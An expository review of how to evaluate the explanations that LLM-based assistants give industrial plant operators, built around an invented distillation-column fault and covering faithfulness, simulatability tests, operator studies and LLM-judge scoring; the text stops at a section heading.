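# Evaluating how well language models explain their recommendations to industrial operators

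## What a language model tells a plant operator, and what needs explaining

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and they produce an answer by repeating that prediction. Several companies now sell refineries and chemical plants software built on AI models that summarises alarms, names a likely fault and proposes a remedy. The operator, who monitors or maintains the plant, decides whether to act. An LLM usually gives a rationale, or stated reason, for its recommendation. Evaluating these explanations means finding out whether an operator can learn from them why the model made the recommendation, and can tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one.

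Researchers have run few such tests with working operators. Most results come from simulated plants, people in other jobs, or language models that grade other models' output, so they deserve different weights.

### The plant and its records

Sensors in a chemical plant measure pressure, temperature, flow and level, and send the readings to a control system. The control system has a target, called the setpoint, for each important quantity, and it moves a valve or changes a pump's speed when the reading drifts from that target. A database called the historian stores past readings, so an operator can view the trend over the last hour or the last year.

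Engineers tune these controls for a limited range of conditions. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes the automation that remains when a fault carries the plant outside that range: alarms, which call a human, and a safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down. The safety system works independently of the ordinary controls and acts without waiting for an operator. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. Trips protect people and equipment, but they stop production, and Alhazmi points out that process-safety incidents concentrate in shutdowns and start-ups. Operators therefore try to correct a fault before the plant trips.

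The evidence they need is spread across several sources. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists alarms, procedures, piping diagrams, interlocks (automatic rules that block or force an action) and process trends. Maintenance departments add work orders, which record the jobs requested and done on each machine, and failure-mode tables, which list the ways a piece of equipment can fail, the signs of each failure and what to do about it.

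### How much time an operator has

Siemens (2021) quotes the definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA). An alarm must indicate a condition that requires a timely response, and a condition that needs no response from the operator should not have an alarm. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, grew out of ISA-18.2. In its current edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC, 2022), the operator's role is to detect, diagnose and respond.

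The usual planning figure for an operator's response to an alarm is ten minutes. According to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE (Institution of Chemical Engineers) Safety Centre, an operator needs that long on average to evaluate the situation, take corrective action and see the reading turn back towards normal. The target load is therefore about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes. About two is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. These are rules of thumb, and ISA concedes on its blog that not everyone agrees with the numbers.

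The average also hides large differences between alarms. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, compares two examples. A high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets can come from too much flow in any inlet, too little in any outlet, or some combination, so the operator has to compare the trends of all six flows with their proper values. A person might manage only a few alarms like that in an hour. When the alarm is "Pump 412 should be running but has stopped", the operator only has to restart the pump or start the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. Most of the difference is in the time spent on diagnosis, which an LLM assistant is meant to shorten.

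Alarms also arrive in bursts. The IChemE Safety Centre gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, when they come too fast for the operator to manage effectively. One fault can set off several alarms. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* notes that a pump that stops unexpectedly can raise pump-failure, low-flow and low-pressure alarms. Hollifield describes a week that averaged a respectable 138 alarms a day but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. By his admittedly crude count, operators would probably have missed 182 of the alarms in those floods. An operator who has time to read a two-minute explanation on a quiet afternoon may not have time during a flood.

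### How an assistant builds its answer

Training gives an LLM general information about distillation columns, but not the current state of a particular column. Other software has to add that to the model's input, called the prompt. This software collects current readings and recent trends. In a step called retrieval, a search program then finds procedures, old work orders and similar documents that match the situation and adds passages from them. The LLM may also call tools, meaning that it outputs a request to another program, such as a historian query or a simulation run, and receives the result as further input. After these steps, the LLM writes the text that the operator reads.

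Alhazmi's experiment gives a detailed example, though it involved no retrieval or human operator. It ran on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that researchers have long used as a test problem. For each safety limit, software calculated the remaining margin and the projected time until the plant would reach the limit. It also calculated the slopes of recent trends and any mismatch between the readings and a model of normal plant operation. The LLM received these derived figures instead of the raw measurements. It could try an action on a simulator, then had to return one diagnosis from a fixed list of twelve and one action from a permitted set. Separate software checked the action before applying it.

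An LLM can only take account of readings that the surrounding software supplies or lets it fetch, so the choice of figures affected what the model could do. When the software also reported how far the plant was from its operating target, the LLM carried out the requested change of product grade in all three scenarios that called for one.

In some systems, a separate fault detector first flags a possible problem, and an LLM then writes the message. The detector typically learns the pattern of normal operation from past readings and flags departures from it. Because the LLM is explaining another program's output, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that triggered the flag.

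An assistant's text can include a summary of what the readings and alarms show, a diagnosis of the cause, and a proposed action for the operator to take. A "recommendation" is the proposed action together with the diagnosis or summary it is based on.

These parts can be right or wrong separately. In 15 of Alhazmi's simulated runs, the basic controls alone ended in a trip. The LLM at its high-effort setting kept the plant within its limits in all 15. A fixed table of rules with the same inputs and permitted actions did too, but it identified the true cause in only 2 runs. The LLM identified it in all 15, under generous scoring that counted a run if any one of the model's successive diagnoses was correct. Recovery is therefore weak evidence that the stated cause was the real one. With less computation for reasoning, the same LLM misdiagnosed a disturbance in the feed composition as a sticking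 valve, and the simulated plant tripped even though every action had passed the software checks.

### Products on sale in 2026

In March Honeywell (2026) launched its Experion Operations Assistant commercially after pilots with customers including Chevron and TotalEnergies. The company says the product captures site-specific knowledge and uses language models to analyse it in real time to warn operators of impending problems. It claims that predictions in the pilots came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded. Honeywell (2025) claimed that in an earlier stage of one pilot, on a coking unit at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the product forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead.

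The vendor reported these figures about its own product. Neither announcement gives the number of false warnings or missed events, or any measure of whether operators understood the reasons for a warning. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) repeated the 5-to-10-minute figure without an independent measurement. If the figure is accurate, the gain is considerable compared with ten minutes for handling an alarm, as long as the operator does not spend the extra time working out what the warning means.

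Some vendors are adding automated decisions to the advice their systems give. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a control-system platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, with a proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in the United Arab Emirates. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* (2026) reported that the platform includes the Operations Assistant and that Honeywell planned to sell it from the third quarter.

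ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, divides the work among four programs that it calls agents. Its press release, published by Chemical Online in September 2026 as *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, describes one agent that looks for departures from normal behaviour across thousands of instruments and another that gives advice, drawing on operating procedures and engineering documents. The other two record operators' observations and draft summaries for the next shift. The company claims that its system is in use at more than 30 plants, but does not state what kind of model writes the advice. Other products, including IBM's Condition Insight, are designed for maintenance staff.

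### A running case: pressure rising in a column

The following case and all its figures are invented. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour leaves the top and passes through a condenser, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. If the condenser removes too little heat, vapour accumulates and the pressure at the top of the column, the overhead pressure, rises.

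| Quantity | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Normal overhead pressure | 1.00 bar |
| Alarm | 1.15 bar |
| Trip | 1.30 bar |
| Pressure now | 1.12 bar, rising 0.01 bar a minute |
| Time to the alarm at this rate | 3 minutes |
| Time to the trip at this rate | 18 minutes |
| Cooling-water flow | 140 m³/h, down from 220 m³/h |

The pressures are of the same order as those in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), where a simulated column runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar.

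Before any alarm sounds, the assistant displays a message: "Fouled condenser, 80% confidence; cut feed by 15%." Fouling is a build-up of deposits on the condenser's tubes that reduces heat transfer. The message cites the pressure trend, the fully open cooling-water valve, a work order from March and a procedure in support.

The diagnosis is wrong. A cooling-water pump has failed, the water flow has dropped by more than a third, and the remedy is to start the standby pump. The message doesn't mention any of this. It still looks reasonable because fouling and a loss of cooling water have the same first signs: the pressure rises, and the control system fully opens the water valve to try to bring it down. The operator can distinguish them by the water flow, because a fully open valve should pass plenty of water if fouling is the only problem.

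Cutting the feed is also defensible, because less feed eventually means less vapour for the condenser to handle, so the pressure may rise more slowly. But the cut reduces production and leaves the pump stopped. Suppose it makes little difference to the pressure, and the operator spends the standard ten minutes evaluating the message, acting and waiting for the reading to turn. Eight minutes then remain to find the real fault and start the other pump.

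### Four qualities to assess

A better diagnosis would have helped this operator, but no assistant will always be right, and the explanation gives the operator a chance to notice when the assistant is wrong. Four qualities of the explanation matter here: a clear rationale, visible evidence, usable uncertainty and inspectability.

Separating them lets a designer test which ones help operators. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) gave three experienced press-line operators two versions of a simulated control panel. One showed only warnings and error codes. The other added causes, cues about confidence and recommended actions. Apak reports steadier trust and less effort with the fuller version, but gives no response times or accuracy scores and describes the study as exploratory. The system was a decision aid trained on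 data from a hydraulic press, and the paper does not mention an LLM. Even a much larger trial with the same design could not have shown which addition helped, because the fuller version added them all at once.

The message about the column is short and easy to read, as a clear rationale should be, but it does not explain how the action addresses the cause. It could add that a fouled condenser can handle less vapour, so reducing the feed should stop the pressure rising. The operator could then test the diagnosis by checking whether the pressure stops rising. A clear explanation can still be wrong, and a fluent account of the wrong fault may be more persuasive than a clumsy one.

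The operator can open all four items of evidence, and each may be genuine. But the pressure and the valve position fit either fault, the work order is months old, and the procedure describes how to respond without establishing what went wrong. An assessor has to check whether each item supports the claim attached to it and whether a decisive item is missing. The second check is harder because nothing on the screen shows that an item is missing.

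The operator cannot tell what "80%" means as a measure of uncertainty. It might mean that eight in ten such diagnoses have proved right at this plant, or it might be a number that the LLM generated along with the rest of the sentence. It also doesn't help the operator decide what to check next. A message that named loss of cooling water as the main alternative, and the flow reading as the way to tell the two apart, would have directed the operator to the right trend, even with the same percentage.

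Inspectability is how far a person can open, check and question the steps behind an output in the time available. The flow reading may be missing because the software never passed it to the LLM, or because the LLM received it but it had no effect on the answer. An engineer would fix these two faults differently, but the operator, with 18 minutes at most, mainly needs to find out that the diagnosis didn't account for the water flow. A full log of the assistant's inputs and tool calls would contain that information somewhere, but a short list of the readings used, each linked to its trend, would let the operator find it before the pressure reaches 1.30 bar.

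## What it means for an operator to understand a recommendation

An operator can understand every word of "Fouled condenser, 80% confidence; cut feed by 15%" and still not know why the assistant produced it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people don't need an explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when they have studied and validated a system well enough to trust it. A trip arguably meets the second condition, because it acts at a fixed limit that engineers can test. An LLM's diagnosis does not, because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which it might fail, so the operator has to judge each recommendation as it comes.

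### Convincing, faithful, correct and useful

A rationale can be good in several ways. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader. Faithfulness is how accurately it reports what determined the LLM's output. Correctness is whether the diagnosis and the claims are true of the plant, and usefulness is whether the explanation improves the reader's decisions or predictions. Two variants of the column case show how a rationale can have some of these qualities without the others.

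Suppose the LLM diagnosed fouling because the March work order recorded deposits on the condenser tubes. Without that work order in the prompt, it would have given a different diagnosis. The message reads: "Fouling, because the March work order found deposits and the pressure is rising with the water valve fully open." This rationale is faithful, but the diagnosis is wrong, since the real fault is a failed cooling-water pump. The explanation may still be useful, because an operator who learns that the diagnosis depends on a months-old work order, and sees no mention of the water flow, has good reason to check the flow.

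Now suppose the assistant identifies the fault correctly: "Cooling-water pump failed, because the flow has dropped from 220 to 140 m³/h; start the standby pump." Every claim is true, and an engineer would give the same reason, but the flow had no effect on the LLM's output. The LLM named the pump because the search program had retrieved an old report of a pump failure, and it would have done so even with the flow at 220 m³/h. The invented rationale does no harm this time, because starting the standby pump is the right remedy. It can do harm later, when the condenser fouls and the assistant names the pump again. The operator may believe the second message, having concluded from the first that the assistant takes the flow into account.

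*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a risk of diabetes but relies on a spurious link between age and unrelated dietary habits.

Checking whether the rationale is faithful takes experiments on the model, such as deleting the work order and running the LLM again. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on explainable AI, treats the faithfulness of an explanation as independent of the accuracy of the prediction. An explanation that looks odd may accurately report a model's poor reasoning or misreport sound reasoning, and the operator cannot tell which by reading it more carefully.

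Nauta and colleagues identify twelve properties that an evaluation should cover. Their terms can confuse readers who move between papers, because they use "correctness" to mean faithfulness to the model, not truth about the plant, and "coherence" to mean roughly plausibility. Eight of the twelve properties are directly relevant to the column.

| Property in Nauta and colleagues | What it describes | Question for the column message |
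|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Faithfulness to the model | Did the work order really determine the diagnosis? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Did anything else influence the diagnosis? |
| Contrastivity | Whether it answers "why not?" and "what if?" | Why fouling and not a loss of cooling water? |
| Compactness | Its size | Can the operator take it in with 18 minutes to the trip? |
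| Confidence | Whether it gives probabilities, and how accurate they are | What does the 80% refer to? |
| Context | Its relevance to the user's needs and expertise | Does it suggest a check that the operator can make? |
| Coherence | Its agreement with what the user already knows | Does fouling fit the history of this column? |
| Controllability | How far the user can interact with it or correct it | Can the operator ask about the water flow? |

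Some of these properties conflict. A complete account of everything that influenced an LLM would be far too long for an operator who has to deal with a rising pressure. Coherence needs the most care, because an invented reason can be perfectly coherent. Yet coherence was one of the two properties that researchers measured most often in papers that introduced an explanation method and measured its quality. In 73 of those papers, they measured only one property, often coherence.

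### Four possible tests of understanding

To find out whether an operator understands why the assistant said "fouled condenser", an assessor could ask the operator to restate the reason, predict the output, say what would change it, or find an error in it.

The easiest test to set is asking operators to restate the reason for a recommendation. An operator who can't do this has not understood the message, but passing is weak evidence of understanding. An operator could accurately summarize a message as "The pressure is up and the valve is fully open, so the condenser must be fouled" without knowing whether either reading influenced the LLM.

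Asking operators to predict the assistant's recommendation is a more demanding test of understanding. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, regard the ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs as a sign that a person understands why it produces its outputs. But a good operator can often predict the recommendation by diagnosing the plant. If the assistant is usually right, the operator's answer will usually match its recommendation, even if the operator knows nothing about the assistant.

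Asking what would change the output gets closer to the reasons. In the variant with the invented rationale, an operator who believed the message would expect a different diagnosis if the flow were normal. Running the LLM again with the flow set to 220 m³/h would show that it still named the pump. But an operator can know one thing that would change the output and miss several others. The altered case also has to be realistic. The column would hardly ever have a normal flow with the pump stopped and the standby idle, so the LLM's response to that case may reveal little about how it handles real faults. Hase and Bansal had a similar difficulty with film reviews, where their edited sentences often contained words that no reviewer would have chosen. They kept those sentences because they wanted to cover all of the model's possible behaviour, including its response to unrealistic inputs.

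The plant most needs the operator to spot errors, but using this to test understanding has two weaknesses. An experienced operator may reject the incorrect fouling diagnosis after one look at the flow trend, without learning anything from the explanation. Another may understand exactly how the LLM arrived at fouling but agree with it because they lack experience with cooling-water systems. The assessor also has to include sound recommendations, as tests of reliance do, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

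The decision to install an assistant should depend most on how well operators spot its errors. An operator who catches the wrong diagnosis can start the standby pump in time, even if they could not have predicted what the LLM would say. The prediction tests are more useful for finding out why operators miss errors, since they help separate operators who misunderstand the assistant from those who misunderstand the plant.

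### Measuring how well people can predict a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim define two forms of the prediction test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output without seeing it, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal reverse this task because the reversed version is easier to run on a large scale. They show the person an altered input and ask what the model will output.

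People bring their own knowledge to these tests, so the score alone doesn't show what the explanation contributed. Researchers therefore measure a gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an operator correctly predicts the assistant's diagnosis in 11 of 20 altered column cases without rationales, and in 15 of 20 with them. Accuracy rises from 55% to 75%. An operator who scores 18 out of 20 both times may understand the assistant very well, but the rationales did not improve their predictions.

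Forward simulation is difficult to use with LLM rationales because they tend to give the answer away. An operator who reads "deposits on the tubes are limiting heat transfer" does not need to predict the hidden diagnosis. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The same procedure would work for an LLM assistant, with past recommendations as the examples.

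### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has the intended users do the real task or part of it, such as operators diagnosing column faults. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task that keeps the essentials. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

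The first level gives the strongest evidence and costs the most. As a baseline for it, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much an explanation written by a person would help. For the column, that could mean comparing the assistant's rationale with a shift engineer's. They also suggest that the time available affects what kind of explanation people need, and name plant operation as a setting where people must understand the explanation quickly. Results from readers with unlimited time may not apply in the control room.

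Few researchers have worked at this level. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining AI models. Only 22% included a study with people, and 23% of those studies used experts in the field concerned, or about one paper in twenty overall. A third of the papers offered only selected examples as evidence. Nauta and colleagues also collect reasonable arguments for leaving people out. User studies are slow, and participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a method that reflects the model more accurately may score worse. That is a good reason not to measure faithfulness by asking people, but an evaluation without people doesn't show what an operator understands.

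In a human-grounded study, Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, using small neural networks (not LLMs) that classified film reviews or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When they combined the two kinds of test, only one of five explanation methods, LIME, clearly improved the students' predictions on either type of data. LIME lists the input features that mattered and estimates a weight for each. It raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. A method that pointed to similar past cases raised accuracy on altered inputs by nearly 10 points. The margins were wide throughout, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

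The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, cite a similar result for LLMs from Chen and colleagues (2023). People found the models' explanations of their own answers very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they let people predict the models. A vendor's survey showing that operators like the explanations is therefore weak evidence that they understand the assistant.

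More recent work has replaced the human predictor with another LLM. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three small LLMs answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge model then predicted each LLM's answer to a second question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Reasoning that the LLM wrote before answering raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an explanation written afterwards raised it by 3 to 4 points.

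Much of that benefit carried over to other models. Reasoning from one LLM, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters as much. This suggests that the judge was mostly learning about the passage. Similarly, a rationale about the column could help an operator by pointing out a relevant fact about the plant while revealing little about how the assistant works.

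Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Using a normalised form of the gain, they found that self-explanations helped a predictor model anticipate the behaviour of every LLM they tested. They also argue that the models drew on information about themselves that an outside observer could not obtain. Their results are compatible with the earlier finding, because a rationale can consist mostly of general information and still include something specific to the model. Neither study had people make the predictions, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that nobody yet knows how closely an LLM's predictions match human understanding.

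### Fourteen control-room operators

Madsen and colleagues point out that in tests with people, it is difficult to make sure that they use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. This problem arose in one of the few studies with working operators, *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The study tested 14 operators. Eight were from mining and ran flotation, which separates minerals from ore with air bubbles. The other six were from pulp production and ran delignification, which removes lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres. Both processes respond slowly to adjustments, so operators have to think ahead.

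The AI model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, but it forecast a key process measurement instead of writing text. The operators saw its forecasts on a dashboard that none of them had used before. The dashboard also showed how often the measurement would lie within certain ranges, how much weight the model gave each sensor (its "feature importance"), and the trends from all the sensors. Brorsson and colleagues call the displays that account for a forecast "explainers". For safety reasons, they held the sessions in a separate room, away from the controls.

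The researchers used three measures. For subjective comparison, each operator described the explainers aloud, one at a time, and then compared them. For forward simulatability, the researchers covered a new forecast with paper but left the explainers visible, and the operator pointed to where the forecast would be and stated the expected rise or fall. For subjective satisfaction, the researchers interviewed the operators and gave them a questionnaire with a five-point scale.

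The spoken comparison revealed that operators with less knowledge of AI had large gaps in their understanding of feature importance. The researchers might have missed these gaps if they had begun by explaining the screen. Other operators used feature importance to decide which sensors to examine.

When the forecast was hidden, only 2 of 7 delignification operators and 2 of 6 flotation operators relied on the explainers to predict it. These four had seemed to understand the explainers better during the comparison. The others used the sensors they normally watch to work out where the process was going. The paper earlier describes six pulp operators and eight mining operators, and it doesn't explain why the group sizes and the total differ here. Either way, about three in ten operators used the explainers as intended.

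The paper also does not report how accurate the predictions were or include a round without the explainers, so readers cannot calculate how much the explainers improved accuracy, if at all. The result shows that most operators did not use the explanations for this task, but not whether the explanations would have improved their predictions.

Brorsson and colleagues suggest that the operators reverted to familiar methods because they didn't fully understand the explainers, or because the task was so much like their normal work. With the forecast covered, the operators had to judge where the process was heading, as they do every day. An operator who does this well can appear to understand the model without understanding it.

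Suppose 18 of 20 hidden forecasts turn out to be right. An operator who predicts the plant perfectly and never looks at the explainers will match the model 18 times, a score of 90%. If the assessors instead choose ten forecasts that proved right and ten that proved wrong, the same operator will match only ten, or 50%. To do better, the operator has to anticipate when the model will be wrong. Brorsson and colleagues, following Hase and Bansal, recommend balancing future tests this way.

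For the column, a balanced set would include pump failures that the assistant misdiagnosed as fouling as well as faults it diagnosed correctly. A plant with a new assistant may not have enough known errors to build such a set. The operators would also see far more mistakes than on an ordinary shift, so the test could measure how well they understand the assistant but not how often they would accept its advice at work.

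The failed test did reveal that the dashboard left out sensors the flotation operators normally used. All eight operators had trouble finding the information they wanted, but the reason became clear only after several follow-up questions. A satisfaction score alone would probably not have identified the missing sensors. The column message has the same fault as the dashboard, since it omits the water flow.

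### Lessons from the EXPLAIN project

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook for developers from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), advises evaluating the AI model and its explanations separately, and warns that operators often don't distinguish between the two. For example, if the assistant diagnoses a fouled condenser and the operator knows the condenser is clean, the operator may give the explanation a low mark even if it accurately shows how the assistant reached its diagnosis. Asking "Is the diagnosis right?" and "Does this show how the assistant reached it?" separately would at least reveal the confusion.

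Operators also tend to turn the conversation to the process, so the guidebook tells facilitators to steer them back to the purpose of the evaluation. That seems right for a test of understanding, but the digressions can be worth recording, since talk about the process revealed the missing flotation sensors.

Feature importance often reflects correlations, whereas operators think about causes. In the column, a fully open water valve correlates with high pressure, so a model might give the valve a large weight. The operator knows that the control system opened the valve in response to the pressure. A display that ranked the valve first could therefore be faithful to the model and still seem like nonsense to the operator.

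The guidebook recommends combining surveys, interviews and realistic tasks, and matching the method to the stage of development, with quick checks for rough sketches and timed tasks once a prototype is realistic enough. It suggests the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire in which users rate nine statements, such as "The explanation was easy to understand", from 1 to 5. The scale records what people think they have understood, so given Hase and Bansal's results, it should be used alongside a task, not instead of one.

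In the project's evaluation with power-plant operators, participants rated feature importance as the most helpful part of a dashboard for detecting abnormal behaviour. Most operators in the hidden-forecast test made no use of it, but the purposes were different. At the power plant, the display could direct a field operator to the part of the plant where the trouble was without teaching anyone how the model worked. The developers added explanations in ordinary language, the form in which an LLM assistant gives its reasons, only after this evaluation. The EXPLAIN Project believes that these explanations are valuable, but the power-plant operators had no chance to judge them.

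## Clear rationales, and whether clarity helps

A clear rationale names the observation, explains how it leads to the diagnosis, states the action and gives the reason for rejecting the main alternative, all in terms the operator uses. "Fouled condenser; cut feed by 15%" leaves most of this out. Setting the 80% aside, the assistant could have written:

> Overhead pressure is 1.12 bar, against a normal 1.00, and is rising with the cooling-water valve fully open. Deposits on the condenser tubes are probably slowing heat transfer, so vapour is building up. I recommend cutting feed by 15% to send less vapour to the condenser; the pressure should then stop rising. Loss of cooling water is less likely because the valve is fully open.

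The operator can now check the prediction that the pressure will stop rising, and can examine the argument. The diagnosis is still wrong. The message's last sentence is mistaken because an open valve passes only the water that a pump delivers, and the flow has dropped from 220 to 140 m³/h. An operator who knows the cooling-water system may spot the bad argument at once, whereas the short message gave no argument to dispute. Another operator may trust the longer message more because it seems to answer the obvious objection.

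Only a test of operators' decisions can show which effect is stronger. Most researchers have instead measured how good the text looks, which is easier.

### Scoring the text and testing the reader

One method is to have experts score the text with a rubric. The levels need anchors, meaning a description of what earns each score, so that two assessors mean the same thing by a 2. A short rubric for the column might look like this:

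| Element | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | None | Names a reading | Gives its value and the normal value |
| Mechanism | None | Names a cause | Explains how the cause produces the reading |
| Action | None, or too vague to carry out | States what to do | Also states the effect to expect |
| Main alternative | None | Names it | Also gives the evidence against it |
| Wording | Operator needs help to follow it | One or two unfamiliar terms | Only terms in use at the plant |

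The original message scores 5 out of 10, counting the pressure trend and valve position it cites. The rewritten message scores 10. "Cooling-water pump failed; start the standby pump" would score only 4, although only its advice would fix the fault. Assessors should therefore score correctness and clarity separately and not average them. Zytek and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *LLMs for XAI*. Their rubric covers fluency, soundness, completeness, awareness of context and length, and they argue that high-stakes uses would need the top score for soundness every time.

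Comprehension questions test what the reader understood rather than the text itself. An operator can repeat a message without understanding it, so a good question should require the reader to work out the answer. For example, "What would you expect to see if the feed cut doesn't help?" is a better question than "What does the assistant recommend?"

Reading time matters too. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) limited explanations to 200 words and six bullet points, citing research on attention and reading speed. At 200 words a minute, a 200-word explanation takes a minute to read, and during an alarm flood more than one new alarm arrives in that minute. The rewritten column message has 63 words and would take about 20 seconds. A short reading time can also mean that the operator skimmed the message, so assessors should record reading time together with the answers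 to comprehension questions.

### Scores from language models

The cheapest method is to have an LLM judge grade the text. *From XAI to Stories* used a procedure called G-Eval, in which the judge works through a list of evaluation steps and then gives a score from 1 to 5. The software doesn't simply take the judge's single answer. It weights each possible score by the probability that the judge gave it:

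score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the judge gives a 10% probability to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the text scores 4.2.

The study graded 660 explanations of forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. For some explanations, the LLM writing them received attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the forecast. For others, it received only the forecast, the inputs and general figures on the forecasting model's accuracy, so it had no information about which inputs had mattered. Explanations written with attributions averaged 4.28 and those written without them averaged 4.24, excluding explanations of forecasts from one statistical model for which the researchers computed no attributions.

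A text can therefore score highly even if the LLM that wrote it had no access to the reasons the text is supposed to explain. The choice of LLM made far more difference. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66 and Llama-3's 3.90, though DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges and may have scored its own style higher.

LLM grades can reflect missing information when the judge has a reference to compare the text with. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) had one LLM describe the flow of work in a simulated workshop, suggest where it was held up and propose improvements. A second LLM compared each description with a model built from the complete event log. Descriptions based on ten events averaged just under 5 out of 10, and those based on 100,000 events averaged 7.9. The lowest band of the rubric covers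 both missing elements and incorrect information, so a low score does not distinguish between them. Van Oerle and colleagues treat the scores as useful only for comparison.

### Ratings from analysts and novices

Two studies asked people about LLM explanations of this kind, though neither involved plant operators. Kubrak, Botchorishvili and colleagues added a chatbot to software that recommends interventions in ongoing business cases (*Explanatory Capabilities of Large Language Models in Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, IJCAI 2025). Twelve process analysts used it on an artificial record of insurance-style claims and asked whatever they wanted. The researchers interviewed the analysts and coded the questions and answers. Ten analysts also answered a survey.

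Fifty-five percent of the questions were about what the output meant, including terms such as "CATE score". Another 18% were about why the software had made a recommendation, and the chatbot answered these poorly. Nobody asked how accurate the underlying prediction methods were. If operators behave the same way, they may never learn the error rate of an assistant that gives it only on request.

The coders rated 98% of the chatbot's answers as coherent but only 75% as correct. Some errors happened because the chatbot skipped a database query or misread the result. It usually corrected itself when an analyst disagreed, but it sometimes reinforced an analyst's mistaken assumption. These percentages are approximate because the coders agreed only moderately on the answers, scoring 0.47 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

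The analysts' ratings were generally positive, but trust in the recommendations was among the lower-rated items. Kubrak and colleagues suggest that the incorrect answers could explain the lower trust. They did not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions. They name operational workers, who decide individual cases, as a group to study next.

The other study is closer to real plant conditions. *AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Glasgow, used recorded data from a water-treatment test facility where researchers had staged cyberattacks. A detector flagged abnormal data and ranked the sensors and valves that seemed responsible. An LLM then wrote an explanation using retrieved documents about the plant and known attack methods. One version used simple retrieval, while the other filtered the documents by component and by the likely aim of the attack.

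Six people with little or no experience of industrial control each saw three attacks, each presented in a different format: the ranking and a plant diagram alone, both with the simple version's text, and both with the filtered version's text. On five-point scales, mean confidence in understanding the problem was 3.0 with the ranking and diagram alone and 4.5 with the filtered text, while mean mental effort fell from 3.5 to 2.3. All six rated the filtered text 5 for trustworthiness, compared with an average of 3.5 for the simple version.

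These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood. Dutta did not test whether they could identify a fault or choose the right action. The thesis separately checks the texts' accuracy on eight attacks, scoring each criterion from 0 to 2. Filtering raised the total from 3.5 to 5.0 out of 6, mostly because the texts named the method of attack more accurately. The score for describing the physical consequence, which an operator would probably care about more, rose only from 1.00 to 1.25 out of 2.

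The ranking identified the right component in all eight attacks, including the three that participants saw. Dutta also tried an attack in which it identified the wrong one. The attacker was manipulating two sensors to cause a chemical overdose, but the top-ranked sensor was a third one that measured conductivity. The LLM confidently described a minor disturbance in conductivity and missed the attack. When it received the three highest-ranked sensors instead of one, it identified the main problem. Nobody rated the misleading explanation, so the perfect trust score comes only from cases where the LLM started from the right component.

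In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw pairs of answers from retrieval-based systems, one objectively better than the other, and did not always trust the better one more.

### Five tasks on energy forecasts

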